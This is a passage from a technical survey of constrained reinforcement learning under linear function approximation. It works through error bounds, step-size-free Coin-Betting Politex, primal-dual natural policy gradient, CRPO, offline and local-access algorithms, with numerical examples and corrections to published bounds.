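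To keep the reward error term at or below 1, the learner needs ε̃ ≤ 1/230, or about 0.0043. Even with unlimited data, ε̃ can be five times ω when d = 16, so ω must be at most about 0.0009. The published factor would allow 0.0017. Limited data tightens the requirement on ω further. If sampling error takes up half of the permitted 0.0043, the bound on rollouts per core pair rises from the earlier figure of about 3 million to roughly 1.5 billion for each policy. State aggregation amplifies ω less. Without noise, ω = 0.01 produces an error of at most 0.02, so the reward and constraint error terms are at most 4.6 and 0.92.

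Much of this magnification can actually happen. Consider a delivery robot that at each step drives fast for a reward of 1 or slowly for a reward of 0. Driving slowly adds 0.2 to the constraint signal. The robot can also switch on its lights, which adds 0.09 without reducing the reward. Driving fast with the lights on earns the full reward of 10 and has a constraint total of 0.9, exactly the threshold. Driving slowly with the lights on reaches 2.9, so ζ = 2 as in the running example.

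Now suppose the learner underestimates the constraint values of actions with the lights on by 0.05 and overestimates the others by 0.05. The lights then appear to reduce safety by 0.01, so the learner stops using them as soon as the multiplier is positive. To reach an estimated total of 0.9, it has to drive slowly 42.5% of the time, which lowers its reward by 4.25, or 85 times ε̃, to 5.75. The loss is this large because an error of about 0.1 in comparing two actions recurs at every step, which multiplies it by 10, and the learner then gives up 5 units of reward for each unit of constraint total it has to make up. The actual constraint total is only 0.05 below the threshold.

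In the original one-state example, the multiplier compensates for such errors. Suppose the learner overestimates both values of the risky action by 0.05 and underestimates both values of the safe one by 0.05. The actions then look equally good at λ = 1.22 instead of λ = 1, and the multiplier adjusts accordingly. The average policy still chooses each action half the time, with no loss, although the bound allows an error term of 5.2. Unlike the robot, this learner has only one way to trade reward for safety, so the threshold alone determines how often it uses each action.

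### The effect of a small Slater constant

A smaller ζ means a larger U, and the reward bound grows with it. The constraint bound does not. Since U is 2/(ζ(1−γ)) and λ* is at most half of that,

(1+U)/(U−λ*) ≤ 2(1+U)/U = 2 + ζ(1−γ),

which is never more than 3. A large U magnifies the error in the combined value, but a high maximum penalty also makes violations expensive, and the two effects nearly cancel. With γ = 0.9 and ε̃ = 0.05, the error terms are as follows.

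| ζ | U | Reward error term | Constraint error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 43 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 211 | 2.11 |

The last three reward terms exceed any possible loss. The constraint terms are more informative, but in the last row the permitted violation is about 20 times the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint.

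Tian and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a learner with local access. If ε̃ is the error in each separate action value, their error term is 5(1+U)ε̃/(1−γ) for the reward, and that amount divided by U − λ* for the constraint. In the running example the factors multiplying ε̃ are 550 and 110, more than twice as large as G and G/5. Most of the difference comes from rounding. Their proof adds 2(1+U)/(1−γ) for the comparison of two policies, 2(1+U) for states that the core set may not cover, and at most U for the multiplier. These terms sum to 252 in the example, but the proof rounds each one up to a multiple of (1+U)/(1−γ), which produces the 5 in the bound.

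In their main theorem, Tian and colleagues state an error of order √d·ω/((1−γ)²ζ) for both reward and constraint. The constraint error contains 1/ζ only because they replace 1/(U−λ*) with 1, after showing that 1/(U−λ*) is at most ζ(1−γ). Using ζ(1−γ) instead gives a constraint error of order √d·ω/(1−γ), with no 1/ζ factor. For ζ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is a hundred times smaller.

A designer could also choose a U above 2/(ζ(1−γ)). In the running example, doubling U to 20 lowers the constraint term from 2.3 to about 1.5 but raises the reward term from 11.5 to 22. The constraint term stays above 1.05 however high U is, because G/(U−λ*) approaches 2/(1−γ) + 1 = 21 from above as U grows.

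The learner usually has to estimate ζ before it can set U. Jain and colleagues first maximise the constraint total alone and subtract b from the estimated result. They note that any policy with a positive margin gives a valid upper limit on λ*, though a smaller margin gives a looser one. Overestimating ζ is dangerous because it can make U smaller than λ*. The factor 2 in U keeps U above the bound on λ* as long as the estimate is less than twice the true ζ. An error of 0.05 does no harm when ζ = 2, but when ζ = 0.04 it could raise the estimate to 0.09. U would then be 222, although λ* may be as high as 250.

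### Coin-Betting Politex

The regret bounds for the softmax and multiplier updates hold only for step sizes that depend on U, T and the number of actions. Jain and colleagues found that a poorly chosen step size has a large effect in practice, so they designed Coin-Betting Politex (CBP), which needs no step sizes in its theoretical form. It builds on an online learning method that treats each decision as a bet on a coin flip.

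A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction of it on each toss. If the coin keeps landing on the same side, the gambler bets a growing fraction of a growing wealth, so the stakes rise quickly without anyone having set a rate. CBP runs one such game for every state-action pair. The outcome of a toss is the normalised advantage of the action,

((1−γ)/(1+U)) · (Q̂(s,a) − the average of Q̂ over the policy's actions in s),

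where Q̂ is the estimated combined value. After t rounds, the fraction to bet is the sum of past outcomes divided by t + T/2. When the current bet on an action is zero or negative, CBP counts only positive outcomes. The next policy chooses each action in proportion to its initial probability times its bet, with negative bets set to zero. If no bet is positive, it returns to the initial policy. A second game of this type sets the multiplier, with the estimated surplus as the outcome. The printed formula for the multiplier does not include the projection onto [0, U], which the general theorem requires and which Jain and colleagues say they apply throughout.

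These policies differ from softmax policies in ways that matter for large state spaces. They can give an action probability exactly zero. Also, d numbers are not enough to describe the current policy, because the bets depend on products of past bets and past advantages. CBP stores the fitted weights from every round, and to act in a new state, it must replay the game there from the first round. With d = 16 and a million rounds, it stores 32 million numbers.

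For CBP, Jain and colleagues obtain

OG ≤ [3(1+U)√(1+KL)/(1−γ) + Ψ]/((1−γ)√T) + ε̃(1+2U)/(1−γ),

where Ψ = 4U√(log((T+1)U)) + 1. The bound on CV is the same expression multiplied by ζ(1−γ). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the initial policy and π*. As printed, KL(π₀‖π*), it is infinite whenever π* never uses an action that the initial policy might choose. The reverse order, KL(π*‖π₀), is presumably what they intended, since it is at most log A for a uniform initial policy.

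The error term again comes from the general theorem, so it also lacks the factor 2. However, Jain and colleagues replace the last U in g(U) with the larger U/(1−γ), which raises the published factor from 120 to 210 in the running example. The error terms become 10.5 for the reward and 2.1 for the constraint, still below the 11.5 and 2.3 from the corrected factor. Coin betting changes only the regret terms, without improving their guaranteed size. For two actions and a uniform start, the regret part of the reward bound takes about 37 million rounds to fall to 1, compared with 1.9 million for the softmax updates with the right step sizes.

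If ζ is fixed and there is no sampling error, the terms due to ω are of order √d·ω/(1−γ)² for the reward and √d·ω/(1−γ) for the constraint. Jain and colleagues contrast this with earlier bounds for two other algorithms, in which the error also depends on a concentrability coefficient that may be infinite.

### Experiments

Jain and colleagues compared CBP with a method they call GDA, which uses the softmax and multiplier updates with hand-tuned step sizes, and with CRPO, which enforces the constraint without a multiplier. They used a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, in which only two cells give any reward or constraint signal. Every action in the first cell gives reward 1 and constraint signal 0.1, and every action in the second gives reward 0.5 and constraint signal 1. From each of these cells, the learner then moves to a fixed cell elsewhere on the grid.

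In this experiment, the practical version of CBP still had a parameter. The theoretical version divides by (1+U)/(1−γ), the largest value the combined total could have. Jain and colleagues report that it performed poorly because this limit is far too loose. They kept the normalisation for the policy but replaced the multiplier update with a heuristic that scales each surplus by the largest one seen so far. The heuristic has one parameter, which they varied from 1 to 500.

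With exact action values, CBP performed similarly across this range, while the results of GDA and CRPO depended heavily on their settings. GDA did badly with the step sizes from the theory. For each algorithm, Jain and colleagues selected the setting with the smallest optimality gap among those that met the constraint with a surplus of at most 0.25. With these settings, CBP converged fastest. When they kept the settings and changed γ to 0.7 or 0.8, CBP again converged faster and varied less. They call this change environment misspecification, but it is unrelated to ω, since the learner knew the exact values or used a separate feature for each pair. In the version with sampled values, CRPO failed to meet the constraint at γ = 0.8.

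The experiments with shared features used the same grid and its maps of 40, 56 and 80 features. CBP's optimality gap shrank faster than the baselines' at all three sizes, and its results again depended less on the settings. The features came from tile coding with a single grid of tiles, so each state-action pair had exactly one active feature. The map is therefore a form of state aggregation, and the error of regression on a core set has no √d factor. Jain and colleagues fitted the weights with LSTDQ, which solves for weights consistent with the observed one-step transitions, using 300 samples per pair. Their bound on ε̃ does not apply to LSTDQ because it covers regression on complete rollouts.

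The second problem was Cartpole with its two constraints, using 4,096 features produced by eight overlapping four-by-four grids. Since the greedy search for a core set is hard in a continuous space, Jain and colleagues tried adding a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration. They averaged over five runs and selected settings that satisfied both constraints with a surplus of at most 6. All three algorithms then achieved similar reward, so CBP's advantage was again that it was less sensitive to the settings.

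These results support the claim that CBP is easier to tune. They do not test how feature error leads to lost reward, because Jain and colleagues measured neither ω nor ε̃, and changing the number of features changes both the fit and the difficulty of estimating the weights. Good performance also does not imply that ω was small, since the multiplier may have absorbed the errors, as in the one-state example. Because the grid is small and its transitions are known, one could test the link directly by computing the exact action values of every policy CBP produces, recording the largest estimation error in each run, and comparing the actual losses with ε̃·G and ε̃·G/(U−λ*).

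## Guarantees that use average instead of worst-case error

The feature error ω depends on the single state-action pair with the worst fit, under the worst policy. Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by following the slope of its expected total in the policy's parameters, usually come with guarantees that average the error instead. For a distribution ν over state-action pairs and weights w, the mean squared error is

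E_(s,a)∼ν[(Q^π(s,a) − ⟨w, φ(s,a)⟩)²].

Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, call an error locally bounded if it is small on average over the state-action pairs that a policy visits, even if it is large at some of them. A mean squared error that is small under one distribution ν can be large under another, whereas a small worst-case error ω keeps the error small under every distribution. The learner's data come from its own policies, but its loss of reward depends on errors in the states that the optimal policy visits.

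### Compatible approximation

The gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the policy's parameters is a vector, called the score, that points in the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Up to a constant factor, the natural policy gradient is the vector w that minimises

E[(Adv^π(s,a) − ⟨w, ∇log π(a|s)⟩)²],

where the average runs over the pairs that π visits. The advantage Adv^π(s,a) is the action value minus the policy's average action value in that state. The minimum is the compatible function approximation error. A learner that uses natural gradients has to solve this regression anyway, with data from its own policy, so theorems about such methods state the error under the same distribution.

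For softmax policies built from features φ, the score is φ(s,a) minus its average over the policy's actions in s. Suppose the one-state example has a single feature, equal to 1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. Under the half-and-half policy, the scores and the reward advantages are both 0.5 and −0.5, so w = 1 fits the advantages exactly. No multiple of this feature fits the action values, 5.5 and 4.5, because the prediction for the safe action is always 0. The worst-case error ω is therefore at least 4.5, although the policy update is exact because it depends only on differences between actions.

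### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

*Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines natural gradient steps on V_r + λV_c with the usual multiplier update. With one parameter per state-action pair, the policy step is the softmax update from the previous section. If the learner knows all values exactly, the average optimality gap is at most 4/((1−γ)²√T), regardless of the number of states and actions.

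With fewer parameters, the policy class may not contain the optimal policy, and strong duality may fail within the class. Ding and colleagues placed no upper limit on λ in this case. They obtained a rate of 1/√T for the reward but only 1/T^(1/4) for the constraint, both up to an approximation error, so halving the constraint violation takes 16 times as many rounds instead of the 4 times needed at a 1/√T rate.

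In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2022; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025), Ding, Zhang and colleagues restored the limit U = 2/(ζ(1−γ)) on λ, improved the constraint rate to 1/√T, and reduced the number of rollouts needed for accuracy ε from order 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁴. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022) made the same reduction with a conservative variant that achieves zero constraint violation.

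The later analysis by Ding and colleagues splits the error into two parts. In round t, the data come from running π_t from state-action pairs drawn from an exploratory distribution ν₀. Let w* be the weights of norm at most W that best fit these data.

- The estimation error is the extra mean squared error, on the same data distribution, of the weights that the learner actually computes. It typically shrinks like 1/√K with K samples.
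- The transfer error is the mean squared error of w* under another distribution, ν*, which draws a state from the visits of the optimal policy and then an action uniformly at random.

If ε_est and ε_bias bound these errors in every round, for the reward and the constraint, then Ding and colleagues prove

OG ≤ C₃/((1−γ)⁵√T) + E·(2 + 4/ζ)/(1−γ)²,

CV ≤ C₄/((1−γ)⁴√T) + E·(4 + 2ζ)/(1−γ),

with E = √(A·ε_bias) + √(χ·A·ε_est/(1−γ)).

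The number of actions A appears because the proof requires accurate values for the actions that the two policies choose, and a uniform draw picks any given action with probability 1/A. The relative condition number χ is the largest value, over all weight vectors w, of the average of ⟨w, φ⟩² under ν* divided by its average under ν₀. It compares how well the two distributions cover directions in feature space, not individual states. If ν₀ samples from the optimal core set according to its shares, χ is at most d, because no feature norm exceeds √d. The ratio of visits under ν* to visits under ν₀ may still be infinite, because that core set omits almost all states.

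In the running example, the theorem's stated factors on E are 400 for the reward and 80 for the constraint, rounded up from the 220 and 44 that the underlying lemma gives. The worst-case analysis gave 230 and 46, slightly more than the lemma because it allows for errors in the estimated constraint total, which this theorem takes as exact. The factors are therefore almost equal, and the two results differ mainly in whether they apply to average or worst-case error. The terms that vanish as T grows are much larger in this theorem. With two actions, features of length at most 1 and W = 10, the first term of the reward bound falls to 1 only after about 630 trillion rounds, compared with 1.9 million for the regret part of the worst-case bound.

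A small ω also limits the transfer error if ν₀ covers the feature space. On the data, the best average fit differs from the best worst-case fit by at most ω in root mean square. At least a fraction 1−γ of the data distribution comes from ν₀, so with χ ≤ d and a sufficiently large W, the square root of the transfer error is at most ω(1 + √(d/(1−γ))). This bound does not depend on any ratio between state visits. For ω = 0.01, d = 16 and γ = 0.9, it is about 0.14.

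### An important state with 1% of the data

Without a bound on ω, one can still bound the transfer error by the mean squared error ε_approx of w* on the data. Ding and colleagues show that

ε_bias ≤ max(ν*/ν_t)·ε_approx ≤ max(ν*/ν₀)·ε_approx/(1−γ),

where ν_t is the data distribution in round t. Each maximum is a concentrability coefficient, and it enters the bounds on reward and constraint under a square root.

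Suppose the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in a state x that makes up only 1% of the data in each round, so the coefficient for ν_t is about 100. Suppose also that x has the same features as a state y, which makes up the other 99%, and that their true values differ by 0.1. The regression's prediction is then off by 0.001 at y and 0.099 at x, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.01 on the data and 0.1 on the optimal policy's states. A fit that minimized the worst-case error would be off by 0.05 at both states.

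The table below gives the resulting error terms for the running example, with two actions, no estimation error and the unrounded factors 220 and 44. The root-mean-square error on the data is 0.01 in every row.

| Coverage | Root of the transfer error | Reward error term | Constraint error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data match ν* | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Coefficient 100 for each round's data | at most 0.1 | 31 | 6.2 |
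| Coefficient 100 for ν₀ only | at most 0.32 | 98 | 20 |

No policy can lose more than 10, so the last two reward terms are vacuous. A learner can aim for a higher threshold to remove a constraint violation, but it can raise the threshold by at most ζ = 2 before the problem becomes infeasible. This increase is large enough to remove the violation only in the first row.

If some weights fit the values exactly and the data determine those weights, the transfer error is zero regardless of the coefficient. Poor coverage then affects the error only through sampling noise.

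These definitions affect Jain and colleagues' comparison with earlier bounds. Their summary of the 2020 method gives a reward bound that contains the square root of ε_b and a constraint bound that contains its fourth root. Ding and colleagues define ε_b as an expected squared error, so a typical error of 0.01 corresponds to ε_b = 0.0001, whereas in the worst-case assumption ε_b is the maximum error itself. Using ε_b = 0.01 for both would make the 2020 method's reward error look ten times too large.

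### Switching between reward and constraint

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) does not use a multiplier. In each round, the learner estimates the constraint total of its current policy. If the estimate is at least b − η, where η is a tolerance, the learner records the policy and takes one step towards higher reward. Otherwise it takes one step towards a higher constraint total. At the end, it draws one of the recorded policies at random.

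In the one-state example with b = 5, suppose the learner starts from the half-and-half policy with a step size of 0.5 and a tolerance below 1. It records that policy and takes a reward step, which raises the probability of the risky action to 0.62. The constraint total is then 3.8, so the next step returns to the half-and-half policy. The learner therefore records only the half-and-half policy, which is optimal.

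The proof follows the distance between the current policy and the optimal one, measured by KL divergence. Let e be the largest amount by which estimation errors can distort the comparison of their totals in one round. A constraint step happens only when the current policy falls at least η short of the threshold, which the optimal policy meets. Apart from terms that vanish with T and errors in the constraint check itself, this gives

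(sum of reward gaps over recorded rounds) + η·(number of other rounds) ≤ e·T.

With η = 2e, if the learner records fewer than half of the rounds, the second term alone exceeds e·T, so the recorded policies must on average earn more than the optimal one. Otherwise, their average reward gap is at most 2e. Every recorded policy misses the threshold by at most about 2e. The factor 1 + U does not appear because the learner never adds reward and constraint values together.

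The theorem for large state spaces uses networks with one hidden layer of m units, and the learner trains only the weights into that layer. Xu and colleagues assume realizability for all parametrised policies, but with a richer family than linear functions. For the reward and every constraint, each policy's action values must belong to a family of infinitely wide networks. They call this condition mild because the family is large. They also assume a limit on how often any policy visits state-action pairs whose feature vectors lie close to a given plane through the origin. Problems with finitely many states violate this second assumption, because a plane can pass through a feature vector that the policy visits with positive probability.

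Up to constants and logarithms, the bound for both reward and constraint is

1/((1−γ)√T) + 1/((1−γ)^2.5·m^(1/8)).

With γ = 0.9, the second term falls to 1 only when the network has 10²⁰ hidden units. The prescribed tolerance also contains a term m/((1−γ)√T), so wider networks need more rounds. However, the printed bound on the violation omits this factor m.

The theorem is stated without a concentrability coefficient, but its proof uses one. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" a constant C_RN that bounds the root-mean-square ratio between the optimal policy's visits and those of every policy in the class. This assumption is restrictive because the ratio can be very large if a policy almost never enters a region the optimal policy uses. The coefficient multiplies the root-mean-square error of the value estimates. In the example with state x, C_RN is about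 10 if the policies choose actions equally often there. The distortion e is then 2 × 10 × 0.01/(1−γ) = 2, and the bounds on lost reward and violation are about 4 each, compared with 31 and 6.2 for the primal-dual method. A violation of 4 is still twice what the learner could remove by raising the threshold.

Jain and colleagues describe this result with a term proportional to ε_b and to the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visits and the starting distribution. The original theorem has no ε_b because it assumes that the values lie in the infinite-width family. Its coefficient, C_RN, is also different from that ratio.

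Xu and colleagues tested their method on Cartpole and on Acrobot, a task with a two-link swinging arm, with two constraints each. Their networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, far from the regime the theorem covers. They found that the method met the limits sooner than a primal-dual baseline and was insensitive to η, but Jain and colleagues found the method highly sensitive to its settings on their grid.

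### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner may be able to improve its coverage while it can still collect data, for example by choosing a better ν₀, but not once the dataset is fixed. If 100 of 10,000 recorded returns come from state x and have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of their mean is 0.5, ten times what it would be if all 10,000 came from x.

A fixed dataset creates another difficulty because its returns belong to the policy that collected them. To evaluate a different policy, the learner has to piece together one-step transitions. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) does this by repeated regression, each time fitting the immediate signal plus γ times the previous estimate at the next state. The method estimates each candidate policy's reward and constraint totals in this way and uses them to update the multipliers. Its guarantee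 requires the function class to be nearly closed under such backups, and the data to cover the states that any policy might reach. Realizability for all policies would not be enough for this method, for the reason the three-state example showed.

*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) assumes realizability instead of closure under backups. One function class must contain the action values of the candidate policies, and another must contain the ratios of those policies' state-action visit frequencies to the frequencies in the data. The error in a policy's predicted total equals, up to the factor 1/(1−γ), the average one-step inconsistency of the value estimate over the states and actions that the policy visits. Reweighting the data by the ratios gives this average without running the policy. The ratios must still be bounded.

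Hong and Tewari's *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) requires only partial coverage, meaning that the data must cover the policy the learner competes with, but not every policy. It assumes linear transitions, which imply realizability for all policies. Their *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) extends partial coverage to general function classes, under a realizability condition that makes every saddle point of the Lagrangian optimal.

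### Choosing between the two errors

In constrained problems, average error is often much smaller than the worst-case error ω. If the constraint value jumps by 1 at the edge of a forbidden area, ω is at least 0.5 for continuous features. But if the fit is off by 0.5 only in a strip with 1% of the data, the root-mean-square error is 0.05. The gap is smaller if the best route runs along the edge, as it often does when the constraint forces a detour. For a policy that spends 30% of its time in the strip, the root-mean-square error is 0.27.

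The mean squared error on the data can be estimated from a random sample of state-action pairs, but no sample can confirm the maximum error. However, the theorems of Ding and colleagues depend on the transfer error, which involves the visits of a still unknown optimal policy. The error on the data can replace the transfer error only if the coefficient relating the two errors can also be bounded.

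Suppose a robot's best route follows a ledge for 10% of its time, but only one in a million state-action pairs in the data comes from the ledge. If one of two actions there steps off the ledge, and the learner overestimates that action's constraint value by 10, the root-mean-square error on the data is only 0.007. The root of the transfer error is 2.2, which makes the guarantee vacuous. If the two actions have the same features and true constraint values of 10 and 0, ω is at least 5, so the worst-case guarantee is vacuous too. The worst-case guarantee would still be vacuous if no sensible policy went near the ledge, but the transfer error would then be small.

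Keeping the average error small over the right states protects the expected total. Errors inside a pit do no harm if the learner's estimates at the ledge are accurate, because the action values there already include the consequences of falling. Estimates from complete rollouts include these consequences. Li and Yang cite the use of rollouts as a reason policy-based methods are considered more robust than methods that build each estimate on previous ones. However, policy-based methods need more data because each new policy needs fresh rollouts, and the best such method they cite needs about 1/ε³ samples instead of 1/ε².

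Li and Yang show how to avoid this in problems without constraints. Their algorithms enlarge the set of plausible value functions or transition models to allow for an average misfit, then act on the most optimistic member of the set. Over K episodes of length H, the total loss is at most a polynomial in H and the complexity of the function class, multiplied by (√K + Kζ), where ζ is the local error. The guarantee holds even if the error at some state-action pairs is as large as a constant.

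## Learning when states cannot be sampled at will

The earlier bounds on the estimation error ε̃ assume that the learner can start rollouts from any state-action pair in a well-chosen core set. Many simulators do not allow this. A physics engine can reload a configuration it has saved, but nobody may know how to construct a valid configuration with given features, and a robot in the field cannot reload anything. Local access permits restarts only from visited states. An efficient algorithm for constrained problems exists in this setting under q^π-realizability, but its guarantee requires far more samples. With online access, efficient learning has so far needed additional assumptions about the transitions.

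### Growing a core set from visited states

Tian and colleagues call their algorithm for local access Confident-NPG-CMDP, where NPG stands for natural policy gradient. It makes the usual softmax and multiplier updates, but it has to build its core set C as it goes. It measures how well C covers a state-action pair by the norm

‖φ(s,a)‖ = √⟨φ(s,a), V⁻¹φ(s,a)⟩, with V = αI + Σ φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the pairs z in C and α is a small positive number that keeps V invertible. A state counts as covered if the norm is at most 1 for every action. Suppose the average returns at the core pairs are accurate to within σ, and B bounds the length of the true weight vector. Then every estimate at a covered state is accurate to within

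ω + √α·B + (ω + σ)√|C|.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor from x = 0 to x = 1 in steps of 0.1, with one action per state, features (1, x) and α = 0.01. The core set starts with x = 0, which covers only positions within 0.01 of it. The robot's next position, 0.1, is uncovered, so the learner adds it to the core set. The same happens at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. These six positions cover everything up to 0.64, so the learner can skip 0.6. After the learner adds 0.7 and 0.9, the core set covers the whole corridor.

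The core set cannot grow indefinitely, because each new pair has a norm above 1 and therefore more than doubles the determinant of V, which cannot exceed (α + |C|/d)^d when features have length at most 1. In the running example, with B = 10 and a target accuracy of ε = 1, Tian and colleagues set α to about 10⁻⁹. This argument then limits the core set to 562 pairs, while their own formula, 4d·log(1 + 4/α), allows 1,420. An error of ω = 0.01 can then contribute 0.39 to the estimates, compared with 0.05 for the optimal core set that a generative model makes possible.

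### Rollouts that stop and policies that freeze

The algorithm groups its rounds into phases. Each phase has its own core set and rollouts, which start from the core pairs and follow the phase's initial policy. At every step of a rollout, the algorithm checks whether the current state is covered. If it is not, the algorithm abandons the rollout, adds an uncovered pair from that state to the first phase's core set, and returns to that phase.

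The first phase now needs rollouts only from the new pair. The algorithm then repeats the phase's regressions and passes the pair to the next phase, where it repeats these steps. All core sets are equal by the time the algorithm stops.

Repeating a regression would normally change the policies, so old rollouts would no longer describe the current ones. Confident-NPG-CMDP avoids this by updating action probabilities only at states that the new pair newly covers. At states that were already covered, each round's policy keeps its old probabilities. Each round's multiplier also keeps its value, because the start state is covered from the beginning. Every stored rollout stayed within covered states, so its return remains valid.

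The policy may still change at uncovered states, which future rollouts could reach. But if n rollouts in a row have visited only covered states, probably only a small fraction of future rollouts will leave them. If values lie between 0 and 10 and a fraction p of rollouts leave the covered states, changing the policy at uncovered states changes the expected return by at most 10p. After 10,000 rollouts without an exit, p is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, so the change is below 0.003. The estimates are therefore accurate for every policy that agrees with the current one on covered states.

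Most of this scheme comes from CAPI-QPI-Plan, the planner for unconstrained problems that Weisz and colleagues published in 2022. That planner always moves to a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated value. In a constrained problem, such a deterministic policy may be infeasible or far from optimal.

### Reusing rollouts for several rounds

Greedy policy iteration needs few rounds, so its total number of rollouts depends mainly on how many it takes to estimate values to within ε, which is about 1/ε². A primal-dual method also needs about 1/ε² rounds, because the multiplier's regret shrinks only like 1/√K after K rounds. If it used fresh rollouts in every round, it would need on the order of 1/ε⁴ in total.

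Tian and colleagues reduce it to 1/ε³ by using each batch of rollouts for several policies. To estimate the value of a later policy π from a batch collected with policy μ, the learner multiplies each rollout's return by the product of π(a|s)/μ(a|s) over the actions taken after the first. If π gives an action probability 0.55 and μ gives it 0.5, and a rollout contains that choice three times, its weight is 1.1³ = 1.33. The weighted average has the right expected value, but large weights make it noisy. In a rollout of 140 steps, a ratio of only 1.01 at each step gives a weight of 4.

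The softmax update keeps the ratios small because its step size is of order 1/√K, or about ε. The learner can make roughly 1/ε updates before any weight exceeds a fixed limit, which Tian and colleagues write as 1 + ρ₀. It therefore needs new rollouts in only about 1/ε phases, instead of in each of the roughly 1/ε² rounds. A greedy update would not allow this because it can give probability 1 to an action that the previous policy never chose.

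Reusing rollouts reduces the total number needed only at high accuracy. With two actions, ε = 1 and ρ₀ = 1, the formulas give about 207 million rounds and rollouts of 140 steps, but a phase lasts only three rounds. Weights of up to 2 double the range of the weighted returns, so the bound requires four times as many rollouts per phase, and reuse increases the total. For ε = 0.01, a phase lasts 203 rounds and reuse reduces the total by a factor of about 50.

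The formula for the phase length is conservative, however. Its proof allows for negative exponents in the softmax update, although the estimated combined values are never negative, and it leaves out most of the reduction in step size from running more rounds. With both taken into account, the same limit on the weights allows phases 22 times as long when there are two actions. Reusing data would then reduce the amount needed by a factor of about 15, even for ε = 1.

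### The query bound

Theorem 1 of Tian and colleagues covers relaxed feasibility. With high probability, the returned mixture policy has a reward loss and a constraint violation of at most

ε + Õ(√d·ω/((1−γ)²ζ)),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, after at most

Õ(d²/(ε³ζ³(1−γ)¹¹))

simulator calls. (For strict feasibility, a second theorem raises the exponents of 1/ζ and 1/(1−γ) to 6 and 14 and also requires ω to be small.)

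The parameters that Tian and colleagues list in the theorem do not multiply out to this bound. The number of calls is the product of the number of core pairs, the rollouts per pair, the steps per rollout and the number of phases. With the listed orders, this is

d · d/(ε²ζ²(1−γ)⁴) · 1/(1−γ) · 1/(ε(1−γ)⁴) = d²/(ε³ζ²(1−γ)⁹).

The explicit formulas in the appendix show that the exponents 3 and 11 are correct and that the short list in the theorem leaves out some factors. The number of rollouts per pair contains the factor (1+U)²/(1−γ)⁴, which is of order 1/(ζ²(1−γ)⁶), and the number of phases contains (1+U)/(1−γ)³, which is of order 1/(ζ(1−γ)⁴). The product is then the stated bound.

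CAPI-QPI-Plan needs about d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) calls for a final loss of ε. Tian and colleagues quote d/((1−γ)⁴ε²), but in that expression ε is the accuracy at the core pairs. Comparing that figure directly with the constrained bound wrongly suggests that the constraint adds a factor of d. When both bounds are stated for the final loss, they depend on d in the same way, and the constraint adds a factor of 1/(εζ³(1−γ)⁵), which is 12,500 for ζ = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. No lower bound shows that the whole factor is necessary.

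With explicit constants, the guarantee is impractical in the running example. The feature error alone contributes 550 × 0.39, or about 213, to the bound on lost reward, although no policy can lose more than 10. Reducing this contribution to 1 would require ω below 0.00005. With δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 10²⁷ simulator calls. The algorithm also stores its rollouts for reuse whenever the core set grows, so its memory use grows almost as fast as the number of calls. The theorem still shows that the resources required are polynomial in d and 1/ε and do not depend on the number of states.

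When ζ is very small, Tian and colleagues suggest replacing it with ε, which gives a bound of order d²/(ε⁶(1−γ)¹¹). One way to justify this is to lower the threshold by ε, which raises the Slater constant to at least ε and adds at most ε to the violation. But ε then also replaces ζ in the feature term, so the bound on lost reward becomes ε + √d·ω/((1−γ)²ε), up to constants. This sum increases when ε becomes too small, and its minimum is proportional to √ω instead of ω. With d = 16, γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.01, the minimum is 4, at ε = 2.

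### Online learning without constraints

With online access, the learner cannot run 10,000 rollouts from the same state. If episodes start from random states in a large space, it may never see any state twice. Most theory for this setting uses undiscounted episodes of fixed length H, with separate weights for each step.

Weisz and colleagues gave the first algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes under q^π-realizability, in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs Is as Easy as in Linear MDPs if You Learn What to Ignore* (2023). According to Ke and colleagues, it keeps a large and complicated set of value functions that are consistent with the data, and acts on an optimistic one. Nobody knows how to do this in polynomial time, and Weisz and colleagues left finding an efficient algorithm as an open problem. Mhammedi's algorithm (2025) also needs polynomially many episodes, but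 replaces the search over these value functions with calls to an oracle for cost-sensitive classification. Given examples with a cost for each possible label, the oracle returns the classifier with the lowest total cost. Finding that classifier is NP-hard in the worst case.

What the learner can ignore follows from a short calculation. Take a state s′ that the process can reach at step h + 1, and two policies that differ only at s′. Let Δ be the difference between their values there. At step h, their action values differ by

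Q^π(s,a) − Q^π′(s,a) = P(s′|s,a)·Δ.

If ω = 0, the left-hand side is linear in φ, so whenever Δ is not zero, the probability of moving to s′ is also linear in φ. Realizability for all policies therefore gives linear transitions to every state where the choice of action matters. In the other states, all actions are equally good under every policy, so the learner can act in any fixed way without loss, but it does not know in advance which states these are.

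### Frozen Policy Iteration

Ke and colleagues avoid both the intractable search and the oracle by assuming deterministic transitions, though starting states and rewards may still be random. Their algorithm, Frozen Policy Iteration, keeps a dataset for each step of the episode and uses a cover test like the one above, with a threshold of ε instead of 1. It takes the action with the highest estimated value if the state is covered, and otherwise takes an action that the data do not yet cover.

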